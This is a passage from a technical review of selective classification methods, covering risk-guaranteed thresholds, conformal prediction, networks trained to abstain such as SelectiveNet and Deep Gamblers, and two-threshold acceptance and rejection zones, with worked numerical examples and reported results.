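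The search can also miss a threshold that would pass. With a perfect network, 1,000 labelled examples, a target of 1% and δ = 0.05, the first step accepts 500 examples with no errors, which gives a bound of 1.05%. This is just above the target, so the algorithm raises the threshold and accepts fewer examples, which makes the bound worse at every later step. Accepting all 1,000 would have given a bound of 0.53%. The search procedure causes the near-total abstention in this case, since the network makes no errors and there are enough data to meet the target.

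Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, measured how sample size affects the coverage of Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters. They tested it on ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, with a target risk of 10% and δ = 0.05. With 25 labelled questions the system abstained on everything, because the minimum is 29, as shown in the table. Coverage rose to 28% with 50 questions, 56% with 100, 68% with 250 and 70% with 500. Most of the remaining abstention was due to the model, which got 17.6% of the questions wrong when it answered them all.

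Mislabelled examples can have a similar effect. Salem and colleagues corrupted some of the calibration labels for another model, Qwen3-4B. Coverage was 85% with clean labels, 57% with 5% of the labels corrupted, and 8.5% with 10% corrupted. When a label is wrong, a correct answer usually counts as an error. If a tenth of the labels are wrong, even a system that accepted only correct answers would appear to have an error rate of about 10%, which leaves no margin for real errors under a 10% target. With 10% of the labels corrupted, only 0.2% of the accepted answers were actually wrong.

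In Gogulapati's experiment, the choice of score mattered more when the calibration set was small. With 250 calibration images and a 5% error target, a threshold could pass only with no errors among at least 171 accepted images or one error among at least 220. Highest probability and entropy both met this condition and accepted about 71% of the test images. No threshold passed for distance to the typical features of the predicted class or for a combination of all three measures, so the system abstained on every image under either score. With 1,000 calibration images and the same network, entropy accepted 84.8%, the combination 80.6% and distance alone 62.0%.

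In the same study, the network's overall error rate was 7.08%, so accepting every test image would have met the 10% target. Because of the guarantee, the entropy threshold accepted only 88.6% of them when it was set with 250 calibration images, and 94.0% with 500 or 1,000. Gogulapati notes that testing fewer rules could raise these percentages, because each rule would get a larger share of δ.

### Conformal prediction

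Conformal prediction, which Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer developed from the late 1990s, provides a guarantee in a different way. It gives each input a set of labels that contains the true label with a probability of at least 1 − ε, where ε is the significance level. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) explains how to turn these sets into a rule for abstaining.

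The method first scores how strange each possible label looks for a given input, for instance as one minus the probability the network assigns to that label. Suppose the true labels of nine calibration scans of tumours have these strangeness scores: 0.02, 0.04, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.25, 0.40 and 0.70. For a new scan, the network gives "malignant" a probability of 0.80 and "benign" 0.20, so their scores are 0.20 and 0.80. To calculate a label's p-value, the method counts the calibration scores at least as large as the label's score, adds one, and divides by the number of calibration scans plus one. Three calibration scores are at least 0.20, so the p-value for "malignant" is (3 + 1)/(9 + 1) = 0.4. None is at least 0.80, so the p-value for "benign" is (0 + 1)/(9 + 1) = 0.1.

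The set contains every label whose p-value is greater than ε. At ε = 0.2, it contains only "malignant", so the system gives that answer. At ε = 0.05 it contains both labels, and at ε = 0.5 it is empty. The system abstains in both cases. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues treat a two-label set as a sign of ambiguity and an empty set as a sign of novelty, since neither label fits the scan well. The guarantee requires only that the calibration examples and the new one were equally likely to arrive in any order, which is true if they all come independently from the same source.

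The promise concerns all the sets, including those on which the system abstains. A two-label set in a two-class task always contains the true label and an empty set never does, so

ε = P(empty) + P(wrong given a single label) × P(single label)

when the overall error rate is exactly ε. Rearranging gives the selective risk:

P(wrong given a single label) = (ε − P(empty)) / P(single label)

Suppose ε is 5%, and 40% of the sets contain one label while the others contain two. Out of 1,000 inputs, about 50 sets miss the true label, and all 50 are among the 400 that the system answers. The selective risk is 12.5%, two and a half times the rate a user might expect from "95% confidence". Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues found that earlier papers had used conflicting formulas for this rate. With their formula, a developer can estimate the rate without new labels by counting the empty and single-label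 sets in a large batch.

Lowering the significance level ε makes single-label sets rarer. With n calibration examples, no p-value can be smaller than 1/(n + 1), so with nine calibration scans and any ε below 0.1, every set contains both labels and the system always abstains. At ε = 0.001, the method needs at least 999 calibration examples to exclude any label. Denis and Hebiri (2015), in *Consistency of plug-in confidence sets for classification in semi-supervised learning*, gave such total abstention as a drawback of the conformal approach.

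Having 1,000 examples removes this obstacle, but the system may still almost never answer. At ε = 0.001, it excludes a label only if that label looks stranger than the true label of every calibration example. If the network made one very confident mistake in the calibration set, giving the true label a probability of 0.001, the system will answer later cases only when one label's probability is below 0.001.

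The conformal promise also averages over possible calibration sets, so a developer with an unlucky set may do worse than ε. To be protected against this with probability 1 − δ, the developer can use a stricter level,

ε̃ = ε − √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

With ε and δ both at 0.05, this level is positive only if n is at least 600. With fewer examples, the system has to abstain on everything. At ε = 0.001, the system would need about 1.5 million examples. The earlier binomial calculation required 2,995 to certify a single threshold at the same rate and confidence, so most of this requirement comes from the formula being loose. Geifman and El-Yaniv chose the exact binomial bound over formulas of this type because of that looseness.

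Developers may raise ε to get usable answers. *Toward uncertainty-aware clinical decision support for treatment response prediction in metastatic NSCLC* predicts whether patients with advanced lung cancer will respond to treatment. It set ε at 0.20 because 0.05 or 0.10 would have left many more patients with both "responder" and "non-responder" in their sets. Even at a fixed ε, the share of single-label sets depends heavily on the task. *MRC-Net*, which identifies plant diseases from photographs, used ε = 0.10 on three datasets. On two of them, more than 94% of the sets had one label. On the third, where the network's first choice was right only 39% of the time, 29% of the sets did. The sets contained the true label about 90% of the time on all three datasets, so the guarantee held even where most sets did not have a single label. A system that answered only the single-label cases on the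 hard dataset could have a selective risk as high as 32%, if every set that missed the true label was a single-label set.

Several methods aim to make conformal sets more useful for abstention. *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) builds sets that are more likely to contain a single label while keeping their average size small. For tasks with many classes, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes a looser rule that abstains only when a set is empty or larger than some limit. Denis and Hebiri fix coverage in advance with a percentile threshold, which needs only unlabelled data. Their rule can't abstain on every input, but it doesn't limit the error rate.

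*LEC* (2025) directly bounds the error rate among accepted answers. At a 5% target, each accepted error scores +0.95, each accepted correct answer −0.05 and each abstention zero. If the average score is zero or less, at most 5% of accepted answers are wrong, because it takes 19 correct answers to offset one error. The method adds a correction for the finite calibration set. Its guarantee is again an average over possible calibration sets, and it does not include the failure probability δ that Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm controls.

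### Guarantees for groups and for single answers

Suppose a system with a certified selective risk of 2% accepts 1,000 photographs and gets 20 wrong. If 900 of them are sharp, with 9 errors, and 100 are blurred, with 11 errors, then a user with a blurred photograph faces an 11% chance of error. The guarantee still holds, because it covers the average over data similar to the calibration set. Gogulapati states that it does not apply to individual images. "99.9% confidence" describes how sure the developer can be that the threshold meets its target, not the share of answers that are right. A 2% target allows one accepted answer in fifty to be wrong. If the data change after calibration, the guarantee no longer applies even to the average.

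Guarantees for each group of inputs narrow the gap between the average and the individual case. Salem and colleagues tested them on ARC Challenge with three language models, a 10% target and δ = 0.05. They divided the questions into easy, medium and hard according to the model's own score and set a threshold for each group. A question that falls short of its group's threshold is then checked against a general threshold, set using only the questions the group thresholds left unanswered. They had five thresholds to certify, including one for a subject level that had no effect on the grouping, so each got a fifth of δ. The table gives averages over 500 random splits of the questions into calibration and test halves.

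| Model | Coverage, one threshold | Coverage, group thresholds | Selective risk, one threshold | Selective risk, group thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 84.9% | 47.8% | 7.0% | 1.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.5% | 47.5% | 6.7% | 2.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 29.4% | 8.4% | 5.4% | 2.5% |

The group guarantee reduced Qwen's coverage by 37 percentage points. Splitting δ five ways accounts for about 11 of them. The other 26 or so come from the group structure, mainly because the questions left for the general threshold are harder than average, so that threshold has to be stricter.

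Group thresholds lower the error rates largely because the models answer less often. With one threshold at its usual coverage, the error rate in the worst group exceeded 10% in at least 70% of the splits. With group thresholds, this happened in 1.0% of the splits for Qwen and 2.2% for Llama. But when Salem and colleagues raised the single threshold until its coverage matched that of the group method, the figures were 1.0% and 2.0%. The group method's advantage is that it finds a safe level of coverage by itself, whereas the single threshold was set using the group method's coverage.

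A guarantee can weaken in practice. With one threshold, Qwen's error rate exceeded 10% in 11% of the splits, although δ was 5%. This is probably because Salem and colleagues tried 100 thresholds without dividing δ among them, and because they measured errors on a finite test half, where the observed rate can exceed 10% even if the true rate does not. They attribute the excess to the small calibration set, but the binomial bound already allows for its size. Their group method reuses questions to set successive thresholds, so its formal guarantee includes an allowance for error. They estimate that allowance at under 1% on average but as much as 34% in the worst case on ARC Challenge. A version that uses separate questions for each level needs no allowance but lowers coverage by 0.6 to 5.5 points.

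On MMLU-Pro, a harder benchmark with ten choices per question, Qwen and Gemma got more than 56% of the questions wrong. Neither model had a useful threshold that could be certified at a 10% error limit, and their coverage was essentially zero with either one threshold or group thresholds. Llama answered 9.1% of the questions with one threshold and 2.7% with group thresholds. Coverage has to be reported for each group, because a group meets its error limit even if the system answers none of its questions.

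Smaller groups would make the guarantee more specific to each input, but each group needs its own labelled examples. The MMLU benchmark covers 57 subjects, and dividing each into three difficulty levels would make 171 groups. To certify all of them at a 10% error rate with δ = 0.05, each group would need at least 78 accepted examples with no errors, or more than 13,000 across all groups. An input unlike any other would be alone in its group, with no labelled examples, so this method can't certify an individual answer however large the calibration set is.

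## Training networks to abstain and limiting how often they do, from 2019

A threshold can only sort predictions by the scores a finished network gives them, and ordinary training is not designed to make those scores separate hard inputs from easy ones. In 2019, several groups built abstention into training, so that the network learns when to abstain while it learns the classes. But if abstaining lowers the training loss, the network may learn to abstain on everything before anyone has chosen a threshold. Designers can prevent this by penalizing each abstention or by fixing how many are allowed.

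### The Deep Abstaining Classifier

Thulasidasan, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2019), in *Combating Label Noise in Deep Learning Using Abstention*, wanted a network that could cope with wrong labels in its training data. Their Deep Abstaining Classifier has one extra output, for abstention, alongside the k outputs for the classes. Let q be the probability on the abstention output and p_j the probability of the labelled class. The loss for one training example is

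L = (1 − q) · [−ln(p_j / (1 − q))] + α · ln(1 / (1 − q))

The fraction p_j / (1 − q) is the labelled class's share of the probability on the real classes. Its negative logarithm, h, is the usual cross-entropy loss, which is close to zero when that share is close to 1. Abstaining multiplies h by 1 − q and so shrinks the first term. The second term charges for abstaining at a rate set by the penalty α (which has nothing to do with the bank's upper threshold α). For a given h, setting the derivative to zero gives the cheapest value of q:

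q = 1 − α/h if h > α, and q = 0 otherwise

The network therefore lowers its loss by abstaining on any example whose ordinary loss is greater than α. The table applies this formula to the husky photograph, where the right class has a share of 0.665, and to an easier photograph, where its share is 0.98.

| Penalty α | Best q at a share of 0.665 | Best q at a share of 0.98 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
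| 0.1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.51 |
| 0.001 | 0.998 | 0.95 |

With a penalty α of 0.001, the loss is lowest when the network puts 95% of the probability on abstention, even for a photograph that it classifies correctly with 98% confidence. This minimum loss is α + α ln(h/α), which approaches zero as α does, so a network that abstains on everything can have a training loss near zero. Its gradients also approach zero, so it stops learning.

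A larger fixed penalty doesn't solve the problem. Thulasidasan and colleagues argue that under any fixed α, the abstention rate goes to either 0 or 1 if training continues long enough. If α is too small, the network ends up abstaining on every example, as described. Otherwise it keeps learning the labelled classes even while it abstains, so h drops below α on one example after another until the network stops abstaining, by which time it has also memorised the wrong labels.

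Their remedy is to change α during training. The network first trains without abstention for a warm-up period, which lasted 20 of the 200 passes through the data in their first experiments. During the warm-up, the algorithm keeps a running average of (1 − q)h, because abstention grows only when α is below this value. It then starts α at 1/64 of that average, so the network abstains on all but the easiest examples, and raises α by the same amount after each pass. As the abstention penalty rises and the network improves, answering comes to give a lower loss than abstaining on most examples.

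They tested this on 5,000 training photographs, a tenth of which they smudged and gave random labels. The network abstained on nearly everything at first, then settled at about 10% between passes 120 and 150. At its best point, it abstained on most of the smudged test images and few others. After pass 160, a lower learning rate let it memorise the random labels. The schedule prevents the network from collapsing into total abstention, but the network can still stop abstaining altogether, so the developer needs a validation set to decide when to end training.

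In another experiment they randomised the labels of all the monkeys in the training set. An ordinary network then gave many monkey photographs a probability of at least 0.9 for some class, usually the wrong one, so a threshold on that probability would have accepted them. The abstaining network abstained on about 80% of the monkeys, but its advantage in selective risk across the whole test set was small.

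### Deep Gamblers

*Deep Gamblers* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) also adds an abstention output, but treats it as money a gambler keeps back. The network divides a stake of 1 between the m classes and a reserve. A bet on the right class pays o times its amount, bets on other classes are lost, and the reserve comes back unchanged. Training maximises the average of ln(o·b_j + b₀), where b_j is the bet on the labelled class and b₀ is the reserve.

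The gambler's best plan is to hold back the whole stake when the reward o times the highest class probability is at most 1. For the husky photograph, a reward of 1.5 gives 1.5 × 0.665 = 0.998, so the gambler should not bet. At a reward of 2.2, the best plan is to bet 39% on husky and keep 61%. Liu, Wang and colleagues prove that a reward below 1 makes total abstention optimal for every input, and that a reward above m makes abstention pointless.

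Between those limits, training can still collapse. On CIFAR-10, networks with a reward below 6.3 learned only to abstain. This is probably because an untrained ten-class network has only about a 0.1 chance of being right, so it does better to keep the whole stake at any reward below 10. Starting with 100 passes of ordinary training fixed this, which mattered because the best single model for CIFAR-10 had a reward of 2.2. After training, the developer uses a validation set to choose a threshold on the reserve. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) gives a rule that needs no such threshold, accepting a prediction if the reward times the largest bet exceeds the reserve. At a reward of 2.2, this rule would accept "husky", since 0.85 is greater than 0.61.

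### SelectiveNet and a target coverage

*SelectiveNet* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2019) lets the developer choose a target coverage instead of a penalty for abstaining. The network learns which inputs to answer and how to answer them. Geifman and El-Yaniv compare this to an exam where students must answer five of ten questions, each on a different topic. A student who studies only the five easiest topics may do better than one who studies all ten.

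SelectiveNet has a shared body and three output heads. The prediction head names a class. The selection head outputs a number g between 0 and 1, and the network answers if g is above 0.5. The auxiliary head also names a class, but only during training. The training loss is

½ [R + 32 · max(0, c − C)²] + ½ A

C is the average of g and serves as the coverage during training. R is the prediction head's average loss with each example weighted by g, and A is the auxiliary head's ordinary loss on all examples.

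Because the shortfall is squared, the penalty rises steeply as coverage falls further below the target. With a target of 80%, a coverage of 79% adds 0.003 to the expression in brackets, a coverage of 70% adds 0.32, and total abstention adds 20.5. Guessing at random among ten classes gives a cross-entropy loss of only 2.3, so even random answers produce a lower total than abstaining on everything. Coverage above the target is not penalized, but the extra answers tend to be on harder inputs, which raises R.

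Early in training, the network hasn't learned the features that make an image easy or hard, so its choice of which examples to answer is unreliable. Geifman and El-Yaniv found that without the auxiliary head, the network concentrates too soon on the examples it has chosen and overfits the wrong ones. The auxiliary head has to classify every example, so they all help train the shared body.

The penalty controls coverage only roughly on new data. A network trained for 70% coverage accepted 77.3% of the CIFAR-10 test images, and one trained for 95% accepted 91.0%. Geifman and El-Yaniv correct this by using unlabelled held-out images to set a percentile threshold on g. By their formula, 1,000 such images are enough to bring coverage within 4.3 percentage points of the target with 95% confidence.

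At 80% coverage on CIFAR-10, SelectiveNet had a selective risk of 0.86%, compared with 1.05% for an ordinary network thresholded on its highest probability, or about 69 errors against 84 among 8,000 accepted images. Networks trained for 90% coverage and then adjusted to 80% did at least as well as those trained for 80%, with a selective risk of 0.79%. *Deep Gamblers* reports 0.66% at the same coverage, but its network also made fewer errors at full coverage (6.12% against 6.79%), so part of that gain comes from a better classifier.

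### Abstention regions under a cap

In *Leveraging Uncertainty in Deep Learning for Selective Classification*, Yildirim, Ozer and Davulcu (2019) start with a trained two-class network and cap the number of abstentions directly. They run the network 100 times on each input with random parts switched off, as in the dropout score. The mean of the 100 probabilities indicates the more likely class, and their standard deviation measures how much the runs differ.

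Each input is then a point in a plane, with the mean on the horizontal axis and the standard deviation on the vertical. Four boundaries divide the plane into five regions. Two boundaries enclose a strip around a mean of 0.5, where the system always abstains. On each side of the strip, the system answers if the standard deviation is below that side's limit and otherwise abstains. Suppose the strip runs from 0.4 to 0.7 and the limit on the right is 0.05. For an input with a mean of 0.9, the system answers if the standard deviation is 0.03 but abstains if it is 0.20.

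To place the boundaries, they use mixed-integer programming, an optimisation technique that can combine yes-or-no decisions with continuous quantities. On m labelled examples, it minimises

errors + ((1 − ρ) / m) × abstentions

while keeping the number of abstentions within the cap. Here ρ is the network's accuracy when it answers everything. The second term is meant to discourage needless abstentions, but it is very weak. With 200 examples and 80% accuracy, each abstention costs 0.001 and each error costs 1, so abstaining on all 200 costs only 0.2. Without the cap, the optimiser would extend the abstention regions until no errors were left among the labelled examples, even if that meant answering almost nothing. The cap therefore does nearly all the work of limiting abstention.

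Yildirim and colleagues capped abstention at 10% to 25% in tests on ten public datasets with between 208 and 2,584 cases. Their regions usually gave higher accuracy on answered cases than abstaining based on the mean or the standard deviation alone, by up to 6.65%. On one dataset, the boundaries fitted the labelled examples perfectly but did worse on new cases than the standard deviation alone. A version for online fraud also accounts for the value of each transaction, since a $50 investigation of a $5 purchase would lose money even if it found fraud.

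SelectiveNet and the capped regions both limit how often the system abstains and let the error rate vary, while selection with guaranteed risk does the reverse. In the earlier table of ten predictions, a target coverage of 80% means accepting the first eight, two of which are wrong, so the selective risk is 25%. A harder task would raise this risk without emptying the acceptance zone. This approach suits a bank with enough staff to review a fifth of its applications, but it doesn't guarantee a limit on the error rate among the other four-fifths.

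### Comparisons with softmax scores

In *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification*, Pugnana, Perini and colleagues (2024) compared 18 methods on 44 datasets, 20 of images and 24 of tabular data. They included Deep Gamblers and SelectiveNet but not the Deep Abstaining Classifier. For each dataset, they trained the networks on 60% of the data, used 10% for tuning and another 10% for setting thresholds, and tested on the rest at seven target coverages from 70% to 99%. To compare tasks of different difficulty, they divided each selective risk by the risk of a classifier that always predicts the most common class.

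An ensemble, which averages the highest probabilities of several separately trained networks, ranked first at every coverage, but at least nine other methods were statistically indistinguishable from it each time. On two-class tasks, abstaining when a single ordinary network's highest probability was low gave a relative error of 0.49 at 99% coverage and 0.36 at 70%. Deep Gamblers was among the worst methods on these tasks. Its relative error fell only from 0.62 to 0.56 between the same two coverages, even though it abstained on many more cases. The statistical tests resampled only the test data, so they don't measure how much the results would change if the networks were retrained.

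Most methods came close to their target coverage, but they abstained more often on some classes than on others. On seven two-class datasets with a small minority class, that class's share of the predictions SelectiveNet accepted at 70% target coverage was 0.375 times its usual share. At that ratio, if a tenth of loan applicants default, defaulters would make up under 4% of the accepted cases. Two methods designed for classes of unequal size kept the minority class's share close to normal.

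Pugnana and colleagues also tested 16 of the methods with a target error rate instead of a target coverage, using selection with guaranteed risk. When the target was a tenth of the error rate from always predicting the most common class, the best method accepted 56% of cases on average, and the worst accepted about 40 percentage points fewer. In a separate test with coverage targets, the top-ranked ensemble accepted images made of random pixels, all of which it should have rejected. It accepted 22% of them at a 70% target and 70% at a 99% target.

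Hasan and colleagues tested whether the extra abstention output is a better score than the softmax probabilities of the same network. They trained two image networks on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, which contains photographs of house-number digits, with three losses that use an abstention class. The table gives the selective risk at 90% coverage for two of these losses. The Gini score uses the sum of the squared probabilities, which is highest when one class has nearly all the probability.

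| Data and network | Loss | Abstention output | Gini score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Deep Abstaining Classifier | 6.69% | 5.75% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Deep Gamblers | 6.79% | 5.85% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | Deep Abstaining Classifier | 4.34% | 3.97% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | Deep Gamblers | 4.28% | 3.80% |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | Deep Abstaining Classifier | 1.62% | 1.04% |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | Deep Gamblers | 1.62% | 1.07% |
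| SVHN, VGG-16 | Deep Abstaining Classifier | 1.51% | 1.24% |
| SVHN, VGG-16 | Deep Gamblers | 1.40% | 1.18% |

The abstention output did worse in every row. At this coverage it also did worse than the other five softmax scores Hasan and colleagues tried, including entropy and the gap between the top two probabilities. They credit the new losses for the good softmax results, since the networks were trained with them. But their tables include no network trained with cross-entropy alone, so we can't tell whether the new losses helped. The networks also had only ten passes with the new losses after 50 of ordinary training, while the original Deep Abstaining Classifier had 180. The results are therefore evidence against using the extra output as a score, but a weak test of the full training method.

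### Cancer pathology reports

Cancer registries in the United States have deployed a Deep Abstaining Classifier. Registry staff read pathology reports and record details such as the cancer's site and histology (the type of tissue and cells involved). These labels are often unreliable. *Using ensembles and distillation to optimize the deployment of deep learning models* explains that one report may describe specimens from several organs but get a single site label. Thulasidasan and colleagues designed their method to learn from unreliable labels.

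The registries' classifier predicts five details for each report. *Global Explainability of A Deep Abstaining Classifier for Cancer Pathology Reports* describes its training and evaluation on 1.04 million hand-labelled reports. When its developers required 97% accuracy on histology, it kept only 22% of the reports and abstained on the rest. The accuracy requirement determined the coverage, and learning to abstain during training did not prevent a very large abstention zone. *Path-BigBird* reports that a model in production at the registries automatically extracts information from a similar share, about 25% of all records.

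Other tasks on the same kind of document need far fewer abstentions. In *Large-scale deep learning for metastasis detection in pathology reports* (2025), a network looked for evidence that a cancer had spread. When it answered for every report, it found 89.4% of the metastatic cases. When it kept 72.9% of the reports and deferred the rest to people, it found 96.9% of the metastatic cases among those it kept. The two results can't be compared directly, because the network that named histologies had a target for accuracy, this result measures recall, and the tasks are different.

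*Deep learning uncertainty quantification for clinical text classification* compared the registries' abstaining classifier more directly with several other methods of selective classification. On reports similar to the training data, the other methods all reached the required accuracy on every task with fewer abstentions. At least some of the classifier's abstentions were therefore due to its method, not the difficulty of the reports.

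## Zones drawn from the highest scores of right and wrong predictions, 2021

The cancer registries' classifier had to learn to abstain during training. In *Acceptance and Rejection Zones for a Classifier's Predictions in Deep Learning*, Samake and Boulmane (2021) proposed a way to sort the predictions of an ordinary trained network. Their rule has two thresholds, so it can discard a prediction as probably wrong as well as abstain on it. The paper appeared in the proceedings of IEEE's *2021 Fifth International Conference on Intelligent Computing in Data Sciences*, held virtually that October.

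Hasan and colleagues set out the method in four equations but don't report how well it performs. They name no dataset or network on which Samake and Boulmane tested it, give no figure for how many predictions it left undecided, and didn't include it in their own comparison of softmax scores.

### Similarity to earlier right and wrong predictions

The developer first runs the network on part of the labelled data and groups the softmax vectors by predicted class, then by whether the prediction was right or wrong. A new prediction scores higher the more its vector resembles those from right predictions of the same class and the less it resembles those from wrong ones.

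The measure of resemblance is cosine similarity. To calculate it, the developer multiplies two vectors entry by entry, adds up the products and divides by the product of the vectors' lengths. Softmax vectors have no negative entries, so the result is between 0, when the two vectors put their probability on entirely different classes, and 1, when they are identical. If a class has N_c right vectors c_k and N_f wrong vectors f_k, the score of a new vector p is

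s(p) = (1/N_c) Σ cos(p, c_k) − (1/N_f) Σ cos(p, f_k)

Suppose the dog-breed network made four "husky" predictions on the first portion of data. The right ones had the vectors (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) and (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), and the wrong ones had (0.5, 0.45, 0.05) and (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). The table gives scores for four more "husky" predictions, including the one for the earlier photograph, whose vector was (0.665, 0.245, 0.090).

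| Softmax vector | Average similarity to right group | Average similarity to wrong group | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.991 | 0.714 | 0.28 |
| (0.85, 0.10, 0.05) | 0.998 | 0.794 | 0.20 |
| (0.665, 0.245, 0.090) | 0.964 | 0.904 | 0.06 |
| (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) | 0.833 | 0.961 | −0.13 |

The developer can keep one vector per class instead of all the old vectors. To get it, the developer scales each old vector to length one, averages each group, and subtracts the average for wrong predictions from the average for right ones. For "husky", the result is (0.28, −0.50, −0.21). To score a new prediction, the developer scales its vector to length one, multiplies it entry by entry with the class vector, and adds up the products. Only the first entry of the class vector is positive, so no "husky" prediction can score above 0.28.

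In the cosine score, probability on labrador counts against a "husky" prediction more than twice as heavily as probability on dachshund, because one of the earlier mistakes had a lot of probability on labrador. The vector (0.60, 0.35, 0.05) therefore scores −0.03, while (0.60, 0.05, 0.35) scores 0.10. Highest probability, entropy and the gap between the top two probabilities are the same for both vectors. If a network often mistakes labradors for huskies but rarely mistakes dachshunds for them, the cosine score could rank its predictions better than these measures do. With only two classes there is no such pattern, and the score normally ranks predictions in the same order as highest probability.

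### The highest score in each group

To set the thresholds, the developer scores the network's predictions on a second portion of labelled data and again separates right from wrong within each class. Each class's upper threshold is the highest score among its right predictions, and its lower threshold is the highest score among its wrong ones.

Suppose the second portion contains three right "husky" predictions, with scores of 0.20, 0.10 and −0.01, and two wrong ones, with scores of −0.13 and −0.15. The upper threshold is 0.20 and the lower one is −0.13. A new prediction with the vector (1, 0, 0) scores 0.28, so the system accepts it. The husky photograph scores 0.06, which is between the thresholds, so the system abstains. A prediction with the vector (0.40, 0.35, 0.25) scores −0.20, so the system rejects it. The system would accept only one of the three right predictions used to set the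 thresholds, which suggests how small the acceptance zone can be.

Hasan and colleagues call the rejected predictions outliers, but they set the lower threshold from wrong predictions on ordinary labelled data, and the procedure does not require examples from outside the known classes. If a photograph of a teapot gave the vector (0.97, 0.02, 0.01), its score would be 0.26 and the system would accept the prediction that it shows a husky.

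The method also needs wrong predictions for every class in both portions of the held-out images. Gogulapati's network got 81 of 1,000 held-out images wrong, which averages about four for each of the ten classes in each portion. With so few, one unusual mistake could move a class's threshold a long way. If a class has no mistakes in the first portion, the second term of its score is undefined, and if it has none in the second portion, it has no lower threshold. Both problems would be more common with a more accurate network.

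### When the thresholds cross

The rule as printed works only if the highest right score is above the highest wrong score. One confident mistake can reverse their order.

Suppose the second portion also contains a wrong "husky" prediction with the vector (0.95, 0.03, 0.02), which scores 0.26. The rule now accepts at 0.20 or above and rejects at 0.26 or below. A new prediction with the vector (0.88, 0.08, 0.04) scores 0.22, so it meets the conditions for both accepting and rejecting. No score meets the condition for abstaining.

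Hasan and colleagues don't say which condition takes precedence when a score meets both. A program that checks for acceptance first would accept everything from 0.20 up, including predictions like the confident mistake, and reject everything else. A program that checks for rejection first would reject everything up to 0.26, including all three right predictions in the second portion. Abstaining whenever both conditions hold would be safer, but it would still reject the right predictions that scored 0.10 and −0.01.

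Thresholds can cross often. If the scores carried no information, every prediction in a class would be equally likely to have the top score, so with an error rate of 10% the thresholds would cross in one class out of ten on average. In a ten-class task, the chance of at least one crossing would be about 65%. A more informative score lowers this chance, but a mistake can still have the highest score in its class even when the score ranks most predictions well.

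### ConfScore's two cut-offs

Other methods use two cut-offs without tying either to a single extreme prediction. Bao, Zaidi and colleagues (2022), in *CNN Confidence Estimation for Rejection-Based Hand Gesture Classification in Myoelectric Control*, worked on recognising hand gestures from electrical signals in the muscles. As Hasan and colleagues describe it, their ConfScore first sorts the softmax probabilities from highest to lowest, multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results. Call this sum x. The user chooses a lower cut-off γ₁ and an upper cut-off γ₂, and

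ConfScore = 0 if x ≤ γ₁

ConfScore = (x − γ₁) / (γ₂ − γ₁) if γ₁ < x < γ₂

ConfScore = 1 if x ≥ γ₂

With weights of 1, −1 and 0, x is the gap between the top two probabilities, which is 0.42 for the husky photograph. If the cut-offs are 0.2 and 0.8, the photograph's ConfScore is 0.22/0.6, or 0.37. Because the probabilities are sorted, ConfScore doesn't depend on which classes they belong to, so unlike the cosine score it can't reflect that labradors are the usual mistake.

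A genetic algorithm finds the weights by repeatedly varying candidate sets and keeping the best. It maximises the average ConfScore of right predictions minus the average ConfScore of wrong ones. Averaging each group separately prevents the right predictions from dominating just because there are more of them. A single very confident mistake has limited influence, since its ConfScore can't exceed 1 and is averaged with those of the other wrong predictions.

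The cut-offs look like the boundaries of three zones, but a score between them doesn't lead to abstention. The developer sets a separate threshold on ConfScore, and the system accepts predictions at or above it and withholds the rest. This threshold maximises

share of right predictions accepted + share of wrong predictions withheld − 1

Accepting everything and accepting nothing both give a value of zero. Any threshold that accepts a larger share of the right predictions than of the wrong ones does better, so this criterion doesn't favour total abstention. If the scores in the opening table are treated as ConfScores, the best threshold for its ten predictions is 0.72. The system then accepts five of the six right predictions and one of the four wrong ones, for a coverage of 60% and a selective risk of 17%.

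The criterion sets no explicit penalty for abstaining, but it implies one. If a network makes 900 right predictions and 100 wrong ones, withholding one right prediction lowers the total by 1/900 and accepting one wrong prediction lowers it by 1/100, so the error counts nine times as much. With exact probabilities, the best rule is to accept predictions whose chance of being right is above the network's overall accuracy. That threshold is 0.9 for a network that is 90% accurate and 0.99 for one that is 99% accurate, so the criterion becomes stricter as the network improves.

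*Geometric Calibration and Neutral Zones for Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Class Classification* (2025) also uses a threshold between the two groups. Its reliability score falls as the calibrated softmax vector gets farther from complete certainty in the predicted class. The average score was 0.579 for 259 right predictions and 0.371 for 51 wrong ones, and the threshold was 0.445. Under the standard definition of the distance, that threshold corresponds to a highest probability of about 0.84. An average right prediction scores well above this threshold, but under Samake and Boulmane's rule it would fall below the upper threshold unless all the right predictions had the same score.

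### A three-way classifier for skin cancer

Abdar, Samami and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty quantification in skin cancer classification using three-way decision-based Bayesian deep learning*, applied Yao's three-way scheme to photographs of skin lesions. Their system classifies the lesion rather than the prediction, so its three outcomes are one diagnosis, the other diagnosis and "uncertain", with no zone for discarding a prediction as wrong.

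Its threshold is on entropy, which with two classes again amounts to a pair of probability thresholds. With a limit of 0.50, for instance, the system would classify a prediction as uncertain whenever the probability of malignancy was between 0.2 and 0.8. Abdar and colleagues don't give the limit they used, and their equation uses the same symbol for the limit and the entropy. They report average entropies of up to about 4, but the entropy of a two-class softmax vector can't exceed 0.69, so their figures must be on a different scale.

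An uncertain image goes to a second stage, which uses a different combination of networks, and only images that are still uncertain go to a clinician. All the networks had already learned general image features from ImageNet, and Abdar and colleagues trained new final layers for skin lesions. For their first dataset, the first stage averages several separately trained networks, and the second stage adds repeated runs with dropout. For the second dataset, both stages use this dropout ensemble.

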